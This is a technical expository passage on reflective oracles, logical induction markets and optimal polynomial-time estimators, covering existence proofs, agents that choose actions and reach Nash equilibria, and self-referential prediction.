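If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, O answers 1 at the threshold 0.6 and 0 at the threshold 0.8, and may give either answer at 0.7. This freedom matters when a program queries O about itself. Let C be the program that submits the query (C, 1/2), which asks whether C is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem lets C contain its own source code.

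Let *r* be the probability that O answers 1 to this query, so that C outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* is below 1/2, C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the rule requires *r* = 1, which is a contradiction. If *r* is above 1/2, the rule requires *r* = 0, which is also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss, which the rule allows because C then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

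If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. These numbers match the reflective agent's beliefs about the sentence G. The agent gave G probability 0.3 but was 70% sure that P(⟨G⟩) was 0.3 or more. The oracle makes no mistakes about itself, though. If we read the answer 1 as "at least *p*" and 0 as "at most *p*", both answers to C are true, since 1/2 is at least 1/2 and at most 1/2. The oracle does not reveal whether a probability equals the threshold.

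### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem again. It considers pairs of infinite tables. The first table in each pair gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second assigns a value to the probability that each program, at each point in its run, will go on to output 1. Any such pair, however wrong its values, determines a set of permitted revisions.

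In the first table, the new entry for (M, *p*) must be 1 if the second table's value for M is above *p*, and 0 if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, the entry can be anything from 0 to 1. In the second table, the new entry depends on the program's next step. If the program is about to halt, the entry is its output, 0 or 1. If it is about to carry out an ordinary step, the entry is the old value of the state it will reach. If it is about to toss a coin, the entry is the average of the old values of the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's bias. If it is about to call the oracle, the entry is the same kind of average, with weights taken from the first table.

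The set of all pairs of tables is convex and compact, each set of permitted revisions is non-empty and convex, and the graph of the map from pairs to their permitted revisions is closed for much the same reason as in the proof for sentences. Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted revisions. The second table in this pair is correct about anything a program does within one step and, by induction, within any finite number of steps, so it holds the true probability for any program that is sure to halt. The first table is therefore a reflective oracle. If the oracle could not randomise at equality, the sets of revisions would not be convex, and C's question would have no answer.

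### Programs that may never halt

The second table also contains values for programs that might never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and never halts with probability 0.3. The fixed point gives this program some value *q* between 0.5 and 0.8, dividing the 0.3 probability of not halting between the two outputs. The oracle answers 1 for thresholds below *q* and 0 for thresholds above it. It thus assigns every program, even one that never halts, output probabilities that add up to 1.

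Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use a looser rule that lets the oracle randomise anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, return to the single switching point *q*, which makes the value easier to recover. If *q* is 0.65, a binary search gets the answer 1 at 0.5, 0 at 0.75 and 1 at 0.625. Each query halves the range, so ten queries locate *q* to within 0.001 without running the program they ask about. If a query hits *q* exactly, the answer may be random, but the search still converges on *q* whichever answer it gets.

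A program cannot contradict its own *q* by searching for it. Suppose D searches for its own *q* until the remaining range excludes 1/2, then outputs 1 if the range lies below 1/2 and 0 if it lies above. If *q* were below 1/2, D would eventually output 1 for certain, so *q* would have to be 1. By the same reasoning, if *q* were above 1/2, it would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* is exactly 1/2, the range never excludes 1/2, and D runs for ever.

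No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a variant of C could calculate the probability that the oracle would answer 1 to the variant's query, without making the query, and then reliably output whatever made the oracle wrong. Leike and his co-authors prove that some reflective oracle is nonetheless limit computable. They call the program that approximates it an anytime algorithm because a user can stop it at any point and get a preliminary answer of unknown accuracy.

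The algorithm numbers all queries. At stage *k* it has a provisional table of probabilities for the first *k* queries, rounded to multiples of 2<sup>−k</sup>. It checks the table by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps, answering their calls from the table with a margin for rounding, and stopping any program that makes a later query in the list. If these runs don't contradict the table, the algorithm looks for a table for *k* + 1 queries that passes the same kind of check and changes the existing entries by at most 2<sup>−k−1</sup>. If it finds none, it backtracks. We already know that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding it gives an infinite chain of tables that pass. Since each stage also has only finitely many possible tables, the algorithm backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. The table at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, and these final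 tables form a chain whose limit is a reflective oracle.

No program can therefore use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. A device that decided halting could compute the probabilities of a limit-computable oracle to any precision, which would make the contrary program possible again. The oracle's values need not show whether a program halts, since a program that outputs 1 whenever it halts may get the value 1 even if it never halts.

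### Choosing an action with one question

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. The designer supplies a program W that takes an action and simulates what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by that action. W can represent uncertainty about the world by first drawing a hypothesis at random according to the agent's probabilities, and it can contain other agents. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1.

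The agent cannot simply run W many times and average the results, because W might contain another agent that does the same. Instead it uses a program E, which runs W once for each action and then outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(W(1)) − *u*(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

Averaged over everything random in W, the probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent submits the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle and outputs the answer. For example, suppose action 0 brings $20, action 1 brings $15, and utility is dollars divided by 20. Then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

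The agent makes one call to the oracle and halts without running E, so other programs can safely run the agent. The single call also handles ties. An agent could instead find each action's expected utility by binary search, but if the two were equal, no finite number of queries would show it, and an agent that had to know which was larger before choosing would never choose. With the single call, the oracle gives some answer even when the two are equal, and either action is then optimal.

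W defines the "if" in the definition of expected utility. This agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. The oracle doesn't help a designer write W correctly.

### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

Two such agents play matching pennies, where action 1 is heads, winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. The first plays heads with probability *s* and the second with probability *t*. For the first player, heads has expected utility *t* and tails has 1 − *t*, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (*t* − (1 − *t*) + 1)/2 = *t*. For the second player, heads has expected utility 1 − *s* and tails has *s*, so its version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*.

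If *t* were 0.6, the oracle would have to make the first player play heads for certain, so *s* would be 1. The second player's E would then output 1 with probability 0, so the oracle would make that player play tails for certain, and *t* would be 0. Every other value of *t* except 1/2 fails in a similar way, so *t* is 1/2. The first player is then indifferent, and the rule for its own query allows any *s*. But if *s* were not 1/2, the second player would prefer one side and *t* would be 0 or 1, so *s* is also 1/2. Each player therefore tosses a fair coin and expects to win 50 cents.

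This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. This is because a player in equilibrium takes the better action for certain and may mix only between equally good ones, just as a reflective oracle answers for certain except at equality.

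Agents that consult the oracle are ordinary parts of a world program, whereas game theory usually starts with a list of players who are separate from the rest of the world and can randomise at will. The agents don't need to be told which other parts of the program are players, and the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. For any finite set of queries whose programs ask only about one another and make a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game. Each query (M, *p*) becomes a player that earns *p* for answering 0 and, on average, M's probability of outputting 1 for answering 1. Because a program may make the same call repeatedly, additional players supply independent copies of the answers. Any equilibrium of this game gives an oracle that is reflective on the set, so any method for finding Nash equilibria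 will also find such an oracle.

The agents also have the weaknesses of Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two identical copies of this agent defect because each copy's W replaces only that copy's output.

### A predictor that can use its own forecasts

An agent usually has to learn what its world is like before it can write W. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of learning to predict a sequence of bits. It averages the forecasts of all hypotheses in some class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The natural class would be all computable probability distributions, but no program can list them, because that would require determining which programs always halt. Solomonoff therefore allowed defective hypotheses, whose probabilities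 may add up to less than 1. This larger class can be listed, but the averaged predictor's forecasts are only limit computable, so a hypothesis that uses them may fall outside the class. The same problem recurs if every program is given an ordinary, deterministic oracle, because the predictor may then need a stronger oracle than its hypotheses have.

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch by completing every program into a proper hypothesis. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, starts from a predictor ξ that belongs to its own class and dominates it. If a hypothesis ν in the class has a shortest description of K(ν) bits, then for every string *x*

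ξ(*x*) ≥ 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν(*x*).

The factor may be tiny, but it doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. A program with access to the oracle can also find ξ's forecasts by binary search, change some of them, and use the result as a new hypothesis. Kusum proves that any hypothesis built this way is in the class, so ξ dominates it as well.

Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits come from some process that no program can predict. Let ν copy ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and give probability 1 to the repetition at the even ones. Since ν and ξ differ only at even bits, the product of the probabilities that ξ gives to the correct even bits never falls below a fixed positive number. Those probabilities must therefore approach 1, which means that ξ learns the repetition rule.

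Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at this. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence that follows the same rule but whose odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability that stays well short of 1. They also showed that a normalised version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn such rules if they are deterministic, but left open whether it learns rules that give only probabilities. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor does, but the question remains open for the normalised version.

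The same argument covers incomplete models, which constrain some features of a sequence and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose a computable model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, depending on the bits so far. (Where it has no opinion, the bounds are 0 and 1.) This time ν moves each of ξ's forecasts to the nearest value the bounds permit. Kusum proves that if the true process respects the bounds, whether or not it is computable, the expected sum of the squared distances between ξ's forecasts and the permitted intervals is at most

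(K + *c*) × ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the bounds and *c* is a constant. If K + *c* were 100, the sum would be at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside their interval would be at most about 3,500 in the whole infinite sequence.

ξ should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the bits to which it gives about a 70% chance of being 1 turn out to be 1. If 1s kept coming up more often than that, a hypothesis that raised ξ's forecasts slightly whenever they were near 0.7 would gain on ξ without limit, which dominance rules out. Kusum's theorem proves this for every sequence, whatever its source, provided that ξ makes such forecasts often enough for their total weight to grow without limit. The weighting has to be a computable function of the forecast, so it must fade out smoothly at the edges of the range rather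 than stop at a sharp threshold.

That restriction matters for a sequence that contradicts the predictor, where each bit is 1 if ξ's forecast for it is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. All the bits with forecasts below 1/2 are 1s, so no predictor could be calibrated on exactly that group. But ξ can make only finitely many forecasts below 0.49, or it would violate the theorem for a smooth weighting of low forecasts, and likewise for forecasts above 0.51. Its forecasts converge to 1/2, the same probability as for the contrary program C.

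Kusum also constructs a version of ξ whose forecasts let a program compute every hypothesis in the class. This version encodes the other hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence passes through at most one of these strings, so the encoding changes at most one forecast along it, and the new version gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ does. It is not known whether a program can also compute every hypothesis from the original ξ's forecasts.

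### Which oracle?

Many different oracles obey the reflective rule. A program that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the oracle's answer, is a version of the truth-teller. It may output 1 always, never or exactly half the time, depending on the oracle. In games, the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep to the left or the right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. In either case, agents that share an oracle predict each other correctly, but only because the oracle already fixes which side they take, so the theory does not explain how they came to agree.

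Wyeth and colleagues need all players to use the same oracle for their results on players learning to predict one another (the "grain of truth" problem), but concede that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind, and find it most natural when an agent is predicting itself.

The choice of oracle also affects what the agents can compute. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, but others are not. An oracle can assign any value *q* to a program that never halts, and the digits of *q* could encode the answers to questions that no program can settle. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every probability distribution is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. Knowing that an agent is computable with a reflective oracle thus tells us little about its power unless we know which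 oracle it uses.

A mixture of two reflective oracles is not generally a reflective oracle. For the truth-teller program, an oracle may always answer 1 or always answer 0, but it may not answer 1 three-quarters of the time. *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out a related problem. There is generally no way to pick an oracle that varies continuously with the programs, so a slight change in an agent's policy can change the oracle abruptly, which makes policies harder to compare. The post proposes an alternative modelled on correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. Mixtures of correlated equilibria are always correlated equilibria.

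Finally, the oracle gives its agents unlimited computing power. Limit computability does little to make this practical on a real machine, since the search above gives no sign of when its answers are good enough to use. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a variant that answers questions only about programs that run for a sufficiently short time, and an ordinary program can compute this variant outright. A contrary program that tried to calculate this oracle's answer would have to run too long for the oracle to cover it.

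## Estimating self-referential quantities with limited computing time

A real agent has to act before it has finished working things out, so it needs estimates that it can compute in the time available and improve later. The probability axioms don't allow for uncertainty about unfinished computations, since an agent that obeys them is already certain of everything it could prove.

The best known argument for the probability axioms is that if an agent's probabilities break them, and it uses those probabilities as prices for bets, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can also make one by knowing a logical fact that the agent does not know, so only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every Dutch book. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore limits the bookmaker's computing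 time, and requires only that the agent avoid losing without limit to reasonably fast bookmakers.

### A market in sentences

Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the agent sets a price P<sub>n</sub>(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means the agent currently gives φ a probability of 75%.

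Meanwhile, a theorem prover proves theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic. D<sub>n</sub> is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day *n*, for example all theorems with proofs of at most *n* characters. It eventually proves every theorem, but any particular one may take a very long time.

The bookmakers are programs called traders. Each day a trader produces a formula that takes the prices so far, including that day's, and gives the number of shares to buy of each sentence on some finite list. (A negative number means selling.) A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write down its formula for day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*. A trader can make a profit without using the meaning of the sentences. For example, if φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 50, it can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and one of the two will be worth $1.

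The formulas must be continuous in the prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or above. This trader trades at every price. This is the same problem as the ticket with no correct estimate, and it has the same remedy, which is to make the trader read the price slightly imprecisely. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must make no trade at some price in between.

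### The criterion

Most of a trader's shares are in sentences that the theorem prover has not yet settled, so we need a way to value them. An assignment of truth values to sentences is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain undiscovered contradictions. Under each plausible assignment, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value.

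A trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days and all assignments plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed sum, but its possible winnings grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, … that meets this criterion.

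Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem prover proves the sentence on some day *t*, the trader could lose everything it has paid, at most 50*t* cents. From then on, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved or refuted. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the theorem prover has proved "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, it can keep repeating the trade. The criterion therefore constrains the agent's probabilities even for sentences that can't be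 proved or refuted.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the criterion as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis (roughly, that no strategy can reliably beat the market). The paper groups logical inductors with bounded rational inductive agents, which make decisions through a market where the highest bidder chooses.

### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. On each day it does the following.

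1. **List the traders.** No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid formula by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list, and the *k*-th trader starts trading on day *k*.
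2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number *b*, the algorithm makes a copy that can never lose more than *b* dollars under any plausible assignment. It does so by scaling down any trade that would risk more. A trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget never needs scaling down and exploits the market too.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* the weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The combined trader can lose at most $2, because that is the sum of all the budgets multiplied by their weights. If any copy could win without limit, so could the combined trader.
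4. **Find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit.** Take any list of prices for the sentences it might trade today. To each price, add the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, and replace any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. This is a continuous function from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. If the combined trader buys a sentence at the fixed point, the price must already be $1, or it would have risen. If it sells one, the price must be 0. Neither trade can make a profit.

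The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader makes at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n under any assignment of truth values. Its profits over all days total less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

Suppose there is only one sentence, priced at *v*, and only two traders. One buys 0.7 − *v* shares and the other buys 0.4 − *v*. Their purchases cancel at the compromise price *v* = 0.55, where the first buys 0.15 shares and the second sells 0.15. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader gains at the second's expense.

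Only the second step uses the theorem prover. When the prover proves a theorem, the assignments that make it false are no longer plausible. Traders that bet on the theorem no longer have to set money aside in case they are wrong, so they can place larger bets and move prices further.

### Getting ahead of the theorem prover

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between, for example, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, and every theorem has a limiting price of $1. A simple program could also give every theorem a limiting probability of 1, by assigning each sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 on finding a proof.

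Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If a fast program can list the theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, …, then the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent, with never more than about a dollar at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Where there is no pattern to find, the price reflects how often such statements are true. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

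Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents logical induction as one way to handle uncertainty about logical facts, and suggests applying it to the sentence "the other program will cooperate". An agent that meets an unfamiliar program then has a probability to work with while it is still looking for a proof.

Logical inductors remain unsure about some general statements even when they accept every instance. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows, and assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for any sentence the theory can neither prove nor refute. The limiting probabilities are therefore not N-additive.

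*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* leaves open how a single computable assignment of probabilities could learn from logical facts. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of such assignments rather than a single one, and no program can compute the sequence's limit.

### Expected values

To value its options, an agent needs estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula with one blank, where the theory proves that exactly one number fits. Examples are "the proportion of 1s among the first 10<sup>100</sup> binary digits of π" and the utility that a program simulating the agent's whole world will return. That program may contain the agent, since the agent can write down the formula without running the program.

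Suppose X lies between 0 and 1, and choose a whole number *k* to set the precision. The expected value of X is then the average, over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of the probability that X exceeds *i*/*k*:

E(X) = (1/*k*) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/*k*) + … + P(X > (*k* − 1)/*k*)].

With *k* = 4, the agent looks up four probabilities. Suppose they are 0.9 for X > 0, 0.7 for X > 0.25, 0.4 for X > 0.5, and 0.1 for X > 0.75. The expected value is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 2.1/4 = 0.525.

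A value of X between 0.5 and 0.75, for instance, exceeds the first three thresholds and so contributes 3/4. In effect, the formula rounds X up to the next multiple of 1/*k* and takes the average, so the true average in the example could be anything from just above 0.3 up to 0.525. The rounding error is less than 1/*k*, and a logical inductor uses *k* = *n* on day *n*, so the error shrinks towards zero over time.

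An average of prices always lies between 0 and 1. A more obvious method, multiplying the probability of each interval by a value from that interval and adding up the results, can give an impossible estimate, because an inductor may not yet have learned that X has only one value. For example, if it gave probability 0.9 to X being between 0.5 and 0.75, and also 0.9 to X being between 0.75 and 1, then even using the lower end of each interval the sum would be 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125, which is more than X can be.

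Expected values calculated this way converge, and in the limit they behave as they should. For example, if the theory proves for every *n* that Z<sub>n</sub> is the average of X<sub>n</sub> and Y<sub>n</sub>, and a fast program can write out all three lists, then the expected value of Z<sub>n</sub> on day *n* approaches the average of the other two. (Choosing actions by these estimates is another matter, because an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes.)

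### What an inductor knows about its own prices

The algorithm that sets the prices is an ordinary program, so the theory can describe it, and some of the sentences on the market are about the market itself, such as "On day 1,000 the price of φ is above 70 cents". The search for a fixed point finds all of a day's prices together, including the prices of sentences about that day's prices. The theorem prover confirms those prices only much later, after working through the whole calculation.

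Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor comes to know its own prices. Take a list of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … that a fast program can write out, and for each day a pair of bounds *a*<sub>n</sub> and *b*<sub>n</sub>, which a fast program can calculate from the prices so far. Choose margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink towards 0, again by a fast program. Then there are errors ε<sub>n</sub>, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day *n*:

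- if the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is between the bounds and more than δ<sub>n</sub> away from both, the inductor gives probability above 1 − ε<sub>n</sub> to "today's price of φ<sub>n</sub> is between *a*<sub>n</sub> and *b*<sub>n</sub>";
- if the price is outside the bounds by more than δ<sub>n</sub>, the inductor gives that sentence probability below ε<sub>n</sub>.

This is a computable, approximate version of the reflection principle. Whenever the reflective agent's probability for a sentence lay in an open interval, the agent was certain that it did. The inductor is only nearly certain that its price lies in an interval, and only if the price is not too close to an endpoint. The remaining uncertainty and the required distance from the endpoints both shrink to zero over time. The inductor's expected value for today's price of φ<sub>n</sub> also approaches the price itself.

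Now consider a daily version of the 0.3 sentence. For some fraction *p* between 0 and 1, let χ<sub>n</sub> be a sentence for which the theory proves

χ<sub>n</sub> ↔ P<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) < *p*.

For each day *n*, the sentence χ<sub>n</sub> is true if and only if its own price on that day is below *p*. As *n* increases, the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* converges to *p*.

This is because traders can profit from any other price. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and today's price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, so a trader that buys a share will make 30 cents once the theorem prover has proved what the price was. If today's price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader that sells a share will keep the 90 cents. If the price were more than a cent away from 80 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy when it was too low and sell when it was too high, waiting for each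 sentence to be settled before trading again. It would win every time, and so exploit the market. The same holds for any fixed distance, however small.

Suppose that on one day, one trader has noticed the pattern and buys 100 × (0.8 − *v*) shares at price *v*, while a second treats the sentence as a toss-up and buys 0.5 − *v*. The fixed point is the price at which their trades cancel, *v* = 80.5/101, or about 79.7 cents. The sentence is true at this price, so the first trader makes about 6 cents on the roughly 0.3 shares it bought from the second. The second trader loses the same amount and will have less influence on later prices.

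A price of exactly 80 cents every day would not satisfy the criterion either. Every sentence would then be false, because 80 is not below 80, and a trader could make 80 cents on each one by selling. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could make 20 cents on each one by buying. So the price must be below 80 cents on some days and not on others. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among the first *n* keeps coming arbitrarily close to 80%, and that no efficient trader can predict which days the price will be below 80 cents well enough to exploit the market.

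The inductor therefore comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the price being between 79 and 81 cents, and later to its being between 79.9 and 80.1 cents. Which side of 80 cents the price falls on remains uncertain. The statement "Today's price is below 80 cents" is equivalent to χ<sub>n</sub> itself, so the inductor gives it a probability of about 80%.

The reflective agent was similarly uncertain about the sentence G, but its uncertainty was a permanent mistake, because it assigned G a probability of exactly 0.3 and G was false. The inductor's 80% matches how often such sentences are true. A reflective oracle answers the contrary program by tossing a coin. The inductor's algorithm contains no randomness, but the last few digits of its price serve the same purpose.

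Garrabrant and colleagues mention another way to avoid the sentence with no stable price. Traders could specify a range of trades they would accept at each price, provided that the graph of these ranges is closed. The proof would then use something like Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's, as it did for the ticket when any payment was allowed at 1/2.

### Guarantees without a deadline

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day, so a logical inductor would still be one if we changed all its prices on day 23 to 0. The results about self-knowledge also concern infinite sequences of sentences. An agent that has to answer a single self-referential question in a limited time therefore has no guarantee about its answer.

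No program can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every error ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a whole number *b* and a day, later than the one calculated for ε = 1/*b*, on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/*b* or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, its price approaches something below 1, so the second search will succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that can describe computations.

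The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. For each list of prices it tries, it has to check every combination of truth values for the sentences the combined trader might trade. With 100 sentences there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the number of sentences grows from day to day. A designer could admit only faster traders, but the inductor would then miss more patterns. A user also can't tell the inductor to concentrate on the question that matters for a decision. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that the way the inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The inductor is intended as a theoretical standard, like Solomonoff induction, and not as something to run.

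Measuring beliefs by what a trader could win from them also works for systems that people can run. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It takes a finite set of propositions with known logical relations and records the probability that a model gives to each. The model's incoherence is the largest profit that a portfolio of at most one share in total can guarantee. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to a proposition and 0.3 to its negation, half a share of each costs 45 cents and pays 50, so the guaranteed profit is 5 cents. A model may also give the same proposition different probabilities when the question is worded differently. If these are 0.7 and 0.5, a trader can sell half a share at the higher price, buy half a share at the lower one, and keep 10 cents. The test uses the model's current probabilities, so it does not depend on what happens in the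 limit.

### The best estimate a fast program can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from a different sort of bet. A car goes past with the number plate 7614829, and a friend, who is plainly guessing, offers 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Numbers of that size are prime about 6% of the time. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little under 1 in 4, so the bet is a good one. (It loses: the number is 271 × 28,099.)

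The question about the number plate can be settled in a known amount of time. Kosoy doubts that probabilities mean much for sentences that can't be. If there are no odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), checking numbers one by one will never show it, and nobody knows whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find. Set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, so a bet on it would never pay out. Logical induction gives such sentences prices anyway and relies on traders to keep the prices consistent. Kosoy instead considers a stream of similar questions and asks for estimates that are good on average.

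Let *f* be a function that gives the correct answer to each question *x*, such as 1 if *x* is prime and 0 if not. For each size *k* there is a probability distribution from which questions of that size come. An estimator P is a program that runs in polynomial time and outputs a number for each question. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(*x*) − *f*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] ≤ E[(Q(*x*) − *f*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] + ε(*k*),

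where E is the average over questions of size *k* and ε(*k*) is an error that quickly becomes negligible as *k* grows. So no other fast program has a noticeably smaller squared error.

Average squared error is lowest when an estimator reports its actual probability that the answer is 1. Suppose 30% of the answers are 1 and no fast program can tell which ones. An estimator that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 0.3, and one that always outputs 1/2 has 0.25. Always outputting 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.21, and no other constant does better. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), there are yes-or-no questions with definite answers for which no fast program can do better than always outputting 1/2.

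Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties add up to an estimate for "one or the other". For properties A and B, dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A among the cases where B holds, as long as B is not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

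An optimal estimator has to match or beat every rival, which is hard to prove for a particular program. Kosoy proves two general existence results, both using a more lenient standard for which errors count as negligible. In the first, the estimator receives advice, a short string that depends only on the size of the question and the time allowed. Every problem then has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best short program for that problem. But the advice may not be computable.

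The second result does not need such help if a fast program can generate questions together with their answers, or at least unbiased estimates of the answers. For instance, factoring a large number is hard, but choosing two primes and multiplying them is easy, and it produces a factoring problem whose solution is already known. The estimator generates a batch of solved examples, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest total squared error.

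### Estimators that estimate one another

So far the correct answer *f*(*x*) does not depend on the estimate. Modelling players in a game, or an agent that predicts itself, requires questions whose answers depend on the estimators. An extension of the theory covers systems of computations in which each computation can take as input the source code of every estimator in the system, including its own. A solution is a set of estimators, each of which is optimal for its own computation when that computation is given the source code of the whole set.

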